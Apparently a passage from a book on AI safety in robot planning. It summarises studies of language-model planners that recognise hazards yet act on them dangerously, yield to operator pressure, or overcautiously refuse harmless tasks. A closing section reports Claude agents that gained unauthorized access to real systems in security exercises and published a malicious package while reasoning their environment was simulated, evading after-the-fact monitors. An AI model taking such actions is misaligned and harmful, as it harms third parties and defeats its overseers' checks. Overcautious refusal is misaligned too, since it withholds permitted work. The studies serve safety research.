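Some changes to the environment don't alter the robot's plan. If a robot pushes a dirty box across a rug, the human can put a protective sheet over the rug, and the robot will take the same route without doing damage. In the corridors, a strong cover over the open hatch does the same. The robot takes the short corridor every day and earns 8, more than the average of 7.6 that a fully informed robot earns in the unaltered building. A barrier across the short corridor on open days also gives an average of 7.6, because it lowers the robot's reward from 8 to 4 on those days. The cover is therefore better unless fitting it costs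 over 4 more than putting up the barrier. With a slack below 4, the procedure would reject the barrier anyway, because the loss of 4 in the plan's value that day exceeds the slack.

In simulations of the box-pushing task, the simulated human had 24 possible changes to the environment to choose from and, after seeing at most five sample routes, found one that prevented all the side effects without altering the robot's plan. Telling the robot which actions were harmful worked no better than doing nothing if the robot couldn't generalize from that feedback, because it often replaced a forbidden action with an equally harmful one. Shaping the environment is also easier to extend to many robots. In a driving simulation with up to 300 cars, filling a pothole helped every car that used the road, whereas feedback required someone to supervise each car.

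Saisubramanian and Zilberstein also surveyed people about such changes, with 180 valid responses for each of two scenarios. About 74 percent were willing to put down a protective sheet for a household robot, and 92.5 percent were willing to install a pothole sensor in a self-driving car. Over 60 percent of those willing would pay for it, at $10 for the sheet and $50 for the sensor. These answers concern a single purchase, so they don't show whether people would repeat a chore whenever a hatch is open.

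This procedure, too, is meant for side effects that are not dangerous, so it gives the task priority. For the hatch, the human should put safety before the task and accept a change even if it slows the robot down by more than the slack. The human also has to recognize the danger from the sample routes, which is easy if a route crosses an open hatch but harder if the crew opens the hatch after the robot has shown its plan.

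### Steering by conduct

The human's own behavior can also change what looks best to the robot. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) study two parties who have the same reward function but different transition probabilities. The party with the correct model commits to a policy first, anticipating that the other will see it and choose the response that looks best in its own, mistaken model.

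In the paper, the AI has the correct model and the human is mistaken. One simulation involves a car on a highway where the faster lanes are riskier. The human overestimates the chance of an accident and can override the AI, but overriding carries a penalty. An AI that knew about the human's mistake did considerably better than one that assumed the human also had the correct model. When the penalty was small, the second AI did even worse than one that adopted the human's mistaken model, because the human kept overriding it and incurring the penalty.

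Finding the best policy to commit to is NP-hard. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximation that works backwards from the last step. For each action the other party might take, it finds the mixture of the leader's own actions that makes this the other's best response, and then selects the most valuable combination. They also prove that the leader's loss from wrongly assuming a shared model is at most

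2γD / (1 − γ)²,

where D measures the difference between the two models' transition probabilities, as ε_T does in the simulation lemma, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.95, this is 760D. No policy can be worth more than 20, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.026. The reviews that NIPS published (2017), the conference where the paper appeared, include complaints that the bounds are hard to interpret and that the approximation has no guarantee.

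In the corridors the roles are reversed. The human has the correct model, so the human should commit first, and the commitment must involve something the robot's model represents. Suppose the model includes people, and someone walking slowly ahead of the robot reduces the value of the short corridor to 3. If the human walks there whenever the hatch is open, and the robot can see this before it chooses, it goes the long way only on those days and averages 7.6. If the robot learns only that someone will be in its way one day in ten, it values the short corridor at 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 3 = 7.5 and takes it every day.

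## Hazards that language-model planners leave out

The delivery robot's model omits the hatch because its designer never added it. A robot that plans with a large language model doesn't depend on a designer's list in the same way. The language model was trained on a lot of text about hatches, wet floors and knives within reach of children, and it can explain what happens to a robot that drives into a hole.

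To avoid a hazard, a language-model planner needs general knowledge (wet floors are slippery), local facts (this floor is wet today) and a plan that uses both. Training on text provides the general knowledge but not the local facts, and it doesn't guarantee that the plan will use both.

Suppose a language-model planner takes the short corridor unless it learns that the hatch is open and acts on that fact. If it learns this on a fraction k of the days when the hatch is open, and acts on what it learned a fraction u of the time, its average reward per trip is 2.2 + 5.4ku. If it never learns that the hatch is open, the average is 2.2, however well it reasons. If it learns this half the time and acts on it 60 percent of the time, the average is 3.82, slightly less than if it always took the long corridor.

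General knowledge still helps when the local fact is missing. Unlike the original robot, a robot with a language-model planner can interpret the sentence "the hatch is open" and can ask whether the corridor has a hatch. In the terms used earlier, general knowledge makes the robot uncertain about the hatch instead of unaware of it. A planner that assigned a high enough probability to an open hatch would also take the long corridor without being told anything, which would recover the model loss but not the information loss.

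### Planning without the danger rules

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on planning tasks that each had a safe solution and a dangerous one. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can do this safely by shutting the knife in a drawer, or dangerously by leaving it on the table.

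Each planner received a formal description of the objects, the goal, the available actions and the starting state, including facts such as "a child is near the table" or "the floor is wet". The researchers withheld the rules that identified dangerous actions, such as the rule against leaving a knife on a table near a child, so the planners had to supply this general knowledge and apply it to the facts. A program checked each plan against the withheld rules. This matches the case in the earlier list of five where the hazard is in the model but not linked to harm.

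Of 12,279 tasks, the main results cover 1,044 that a panel of seven language models had found difficult. The best planner, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, failed to produce a valid plan on only 0.4 percent of them, but produced a valid and dangerous plan on 28.3 percent. The last column of the table gives the share of plans that avoided danger, whether or not they were valid. To calculate this share, the checker ran each plan as if every action were possible.

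| Language model | Valid plans | Valid and safe plans | Plans that avoided danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.0% | 81.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp, with reasoning | 99.3% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 44.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 52.5% | 21.6% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.5% | 0% | 41.4% |

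Among the 18 open models, a tenfold increase in the number of parameters was associated with 26.8 percentage points more valid plans, but only 4.5 points more plans that avoided danger. Across all 23 models, the share of plans that were both valid and safe was close to the product of the table's other two columns. Larger models therefore produced more valid and safe plans mainly because more of their plans were valid, which also meant they produced more dangerous plans that a robot could carry out. The share of tasks with a valid but dangerous plan was 0.5 percent for the smaller Llama model in the table and 30.9 percent for the larger one.

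The product is less accurate for middling planners. It predicts 27.3 percent for the larger Llama model, which achieved 21.6 percent. One possible reason is that the safe plan typically needs an extra action, so a weak planner is more likely to get the dangerous plan right than the safe one. Tasks where safety took more additional actions were harder to complete safely, but no harder to complete if safety is disregarded.

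Some dangers were also harder to recognize. GPT-5 planned safely on 86.9 percent of tasks with physical dangers but on only 63.5 percent of those where the robot could violate privacy or social norms, for example by interrupting a church service to make a delivery. Irrelevant details, which are common in real buildings, also made plans less safe. When up to 64 useless actions were added to a task description, GPT-5 mini's plans were still almost all valid, but the share that were safe fell by 22.9 percentage points.

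### Recognizing a hazard and acting on it

A planner that leaves a knife near a child may fail to recognize the danger, or may recognize it but fail to act on it. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separated these possibilities by giving the same language model two tasks in a simulated kitchen. In the first, the model reported any hazard in a scene, such as a phone lying in the sink. In the second, it had to choose the next action in a household task, such as washing a knife, and deal with any hazard first. It received either images alone or images with an accurate written description of the scene.

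| Language model | What it received | Recognized the hazard | Acted on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 52.5% | 33.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images and description | 92.5% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3 VL, 32 billion parameters | Images | 35.1% | 10.3% |
| Qwen 3 VL, 32 billion parameters | Images and description | 57.2% | 19.7% |

The description raised Gemini's recognition rate by 40 points, which suggests that the model had the general knowledge but could not extract the local facts from the images. Even with the description, Gemini acted on hazards 32 points less often than it recognized them. The scoring was strict, since the planner had to take the one accepted corrective action immediately. But Qwen chose the expected action 80.7 percent of the time when there was no hazard, so a general inability to plan does not explain its score of 19.7 percent when there was one.

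Torres-Fonseca and colleagues then had a second copy of the same model look for hazards and report them to the planner. Qwen's average rate of action rose to 32.5 percent. The rate rose from 0.7 to 71.1 percent for misused appliances but fell from 71.2 to 43.7 percent for fire hazards. A separate checker also needs to be selective. When shown scenes with no added hazard, nearly all the models reported a hazard more than half the time.

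The gap between judging an action and planning safely is wider for longer tasks. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models complete written descriptions of household scenes with an average of 96 objects and 12 hazards. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 99.2 percent of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time. It completed 93.4 percent of tasks when it planned them in full, but only 35.8 percent without causing a hazard or leaving one behind, such as a burner still on.

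Reminders helped a great deal. Gemini's rate of safe completion rose to 58.0 percent with examples of safe plans, to 76.1 percent with written guidelines added, and to 78.2 percent when it also reviewed its own plan. However, the guidelines summarized the hazards in the benchmark, so somebody had to know what the planner was likely to overlook. Reviewing the plan also made some planners too cautious to finish certain tasks. When this step was added, GPT-5 mini's completion rate fell from 79.8 to 60.9 percent, and its rate of safe completion also fell.

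### Where a correct prediction goes wrong

A planner can recognize a hazard, decide to deal with it and still fail. *ResponsibleRobotBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traced these failures through 23 simulated tasks, each run 100 times. Its success rates are out of date because it tested five older models, but its records show where each plan failed.

In one task, a robot has to cut fruit while a person's hand is close to the knife. GPT-4o mini identified the danger to the person in all 100 runs. It could have asked for help but never did, and every run ended unsafely. GPT-4o also identified the danger every time, asked for help in 88 runs and finished safely in 80.

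In another task, the robot has to water a plant beside a power strip. In one set of 100 runs, GPT-4o mini correctly predicted an electrical hazard every time. But in 52 of them, its first plan had the robot put the strip down somewhere safe without picking it up first. The strip stayed where it was, and in 32 of those 52 runs the robot watered the plant anyway.

This planner became more dangerous when the watering task was made easier. With a simpler grip on the watering can, it completed the task in all 100 runs instead of 64, but its safe completions fell from 36 to none. In tests on four tasks, all three models left the scene in a safe state more often when given explicit safety instructions, but GPT-4o also left more tasks unfinished, so its rate of safe completion fell from 59 to 21 percent.

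### Current models in control of a robot arm

The newest comparison, *SayDo* (Alt, 2026), tests whether models that answer safely in conversation also act safely when controlling a robot. It gave six current models eleven laboratory and household tasks in which the instruction was harmless but the scene contained a hazard. In one task, a run sheet called for combining two bottles that turned out to contain bleach and hydrochloric acid. Each task appeared in six forms, from a chat question about an imaginary robot to control of a simulated arm, and every form included the fact that revealed the hazard. If a model refused, a scripted operator pressed it to comply up to three times without adding any information about the danger.

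Overall, the models took the dangerous action in 14 percent of chat episodes and 47 percent of episodes with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2 to 80 percent, Kimi K3 from 12 to 80, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42 to 90. Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent in all six forms, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 10 percent.

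In 73 percent of unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted, so few of these failures came from failing to recognize it. In one episode, DeepSeek's reasoning stated that bleach and hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas. The model decided to pour anyway and mention the hazard in its report, then told the operator that the run sheet specified exactly this.

Fable, by contrast, failed mostly by giving way to the operator. In the 220 episodes where it controlled a robot step by step, it did so in 54 and followed the original instruction into danger in only two others. The operator's first reassurance was usually enough to make a model give way, although it didn't show that the operator understood the hazard. Alt suggests that an operator who overrides a refusal should have to acknowledge the specific danger. The delivery robot would then obey "stop" at once but ask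 "Do you know the hatch is open?" before obeying "go ahead".

The GPT models never gave in, but when controlling a robot they left 20 and 28 percent of the harmless versions of the tasks unfinished. When a dangerous task also had a safe solution, they declined or asked a question 84 percent of the time.

The corridor example shows how much each kind of error matters. A planner that always chose correctly, using the long corridor only when it needed to, would average 7.6. One that took the short corridor on 80 percent of open days, and otherwise chose correctly, would average 3.28. One that refused to move on every open day and on a quarter of the others would average 5.4, which is still better than always taking the long corridor. With a milder hazard, the refusals could easily lower the average more than the accidents.

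### When the local fact does not reach the planner

In all of these tests, the planner's input included the fact that revealed the hazard. In real buildings, that fact may be missing. The survey *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a planner cannot enforce a constraint about a hazard that perception has missed.

Whether a model recognizes a problem can depend on whether it gets the facts as text or as images. In one of Alt's tasks, the robot is told to light a candle under a cotton curtain. The models lit it in 26 of 60 episodes when a written description put the curtain a few centimeters above the wick, and in 57 when they had to judge the distance from a picture. In another task, text led to more mistakes than images. The "mug" the robot is told to pick up is a picture on a monitor. A sensor log described it as "on the screen", which most models took to mean a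 real mug standing on the monitor. They tried to grasp it in 50 of 60 episodes, compared with 30 when they had camera images.

Neither the picture nor the log would show an open hatch around a corner, so the planner could learn of it only by asking or being told. A conversation like those used for model reconciliation could supply the fact, but only if the human realizes that the planner needs it. People may be even less likely to warn a robot that talks fluently about hatches, because its general knowledge makes it seem to know about this one.

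### Will better models close the gap?

On an optimistic reading, these failures are temporary because language models already contain knowledge of most everyday dangers and will apply it more reliably as they improve. If so, stronger models should produce fewer dangerous plans from the same facts, and their plans should more often account for the hazards they can recognize.

On the other reading, planners will continue to leave out hazards because they lack local facts and make poor use of what they know. If so, they will keep choosing actions whose dangers they can name, better planning alone will not make them safer, and supplying a missing fact will often help more than using a larger model.

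If scale means the number of parameters, the evidence favors the second reading. Extending their trend for open models, Zhang, Qu and colleagues estimate that matching GPT-5's avoidance of danger would take roughly 200,000 trillion parameters. This figure isn't a reliable forecast, but it shows how little size alone contributed. Reasoning wasn't sufficient either. It raised DeepSeek V3.2 Exp's share of valid plans by 47.8 percentage points, but the model's share of plans that avoided danger rose only from 46.4 to 56.9 percent.

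Better training may get planners to act on what they know about hazards. GPT-5 and two Gemini models avoided danger far more often than any open model, and the two GPT-6 models in Alt's tests rarely did harm even when they controlled the arm. Alt tentatively suggests that safety training usually covers conversations better than robot control, and that some developers have trained their models more broadly. But the developers have not published enough about their methods to confirm this, and Alt's eleven tasks are too few to rank individual models with confidence. The newest open-weight models were also among the most dangerous, so newer models are not necessarily safer.

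None of this evidence suggests that training can make up for a missing local fact. A better language model may help a robot identify more in a picture or ask a better question, but its training data can't show whether a particular hatch is open this morning.

### Agents told that nothing was real

In a limiting case, people gave software agents a false fact about their local setting. Anthropic disclosed in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three real organizations during security exercises. It added a fourth incident and a fuller analysis in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

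In each exercise, an agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the agent online. The people running the exercises knew that attacking a real company would cause harm, but thought that the agents couldn't reach one. The agents also knew that such an attack would cause harm, and they received evidence that the systems they were reaching were real. Unlike in the corridor, the humans were wrong about the surroundings, and the agents could correct them.

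Anthropic's July account treated the incidents mostly as operational failures, in which the agents attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations. The September assessment rejects this explanation as too simple and describes two faults in the agents themselves. They interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued the task recklessly even when it might do harm.

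The case is therefore only partly an example of an omitted hazard, because the agents discussed the possibility that the systems were real. They could have used Bayes' rule to update the probability of that. Suppose an agent trusted its instructions enough to put the chance of a live connection at 1 percent, and then saw a sign 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance should rise to about 17 percent, which would already be a strong reason to stop and ask. A second, independent sign of the same strength should raise it to about 80 percent.

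In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository while repeatedly reasoning that its environment was simulated. When Anthropic showed individual outputs from that run to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to recognize that the outputs came from real systems. Anthropic also reran parts of the exercise with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The agent became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, which a missing fact cannot explain.

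Claude Opus 4.7 came closer to lacking a fact, because its instructions did not state which systems were in scope. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it, because the company was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the agent went ahead much less often. It should still have checked whether the company was in scope, since it had reason to think a mistake would affect real people.

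In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Better training may again explain the improvement. However, Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world, because the newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their environment was simulated.

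An agent's mistaken account of its situation can also mislead whoever supervises it. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that read an agent's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the systems were simulated. Monitors that block harmful actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Some protections, like a cover over the hatch, work whatever the agent believes. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.
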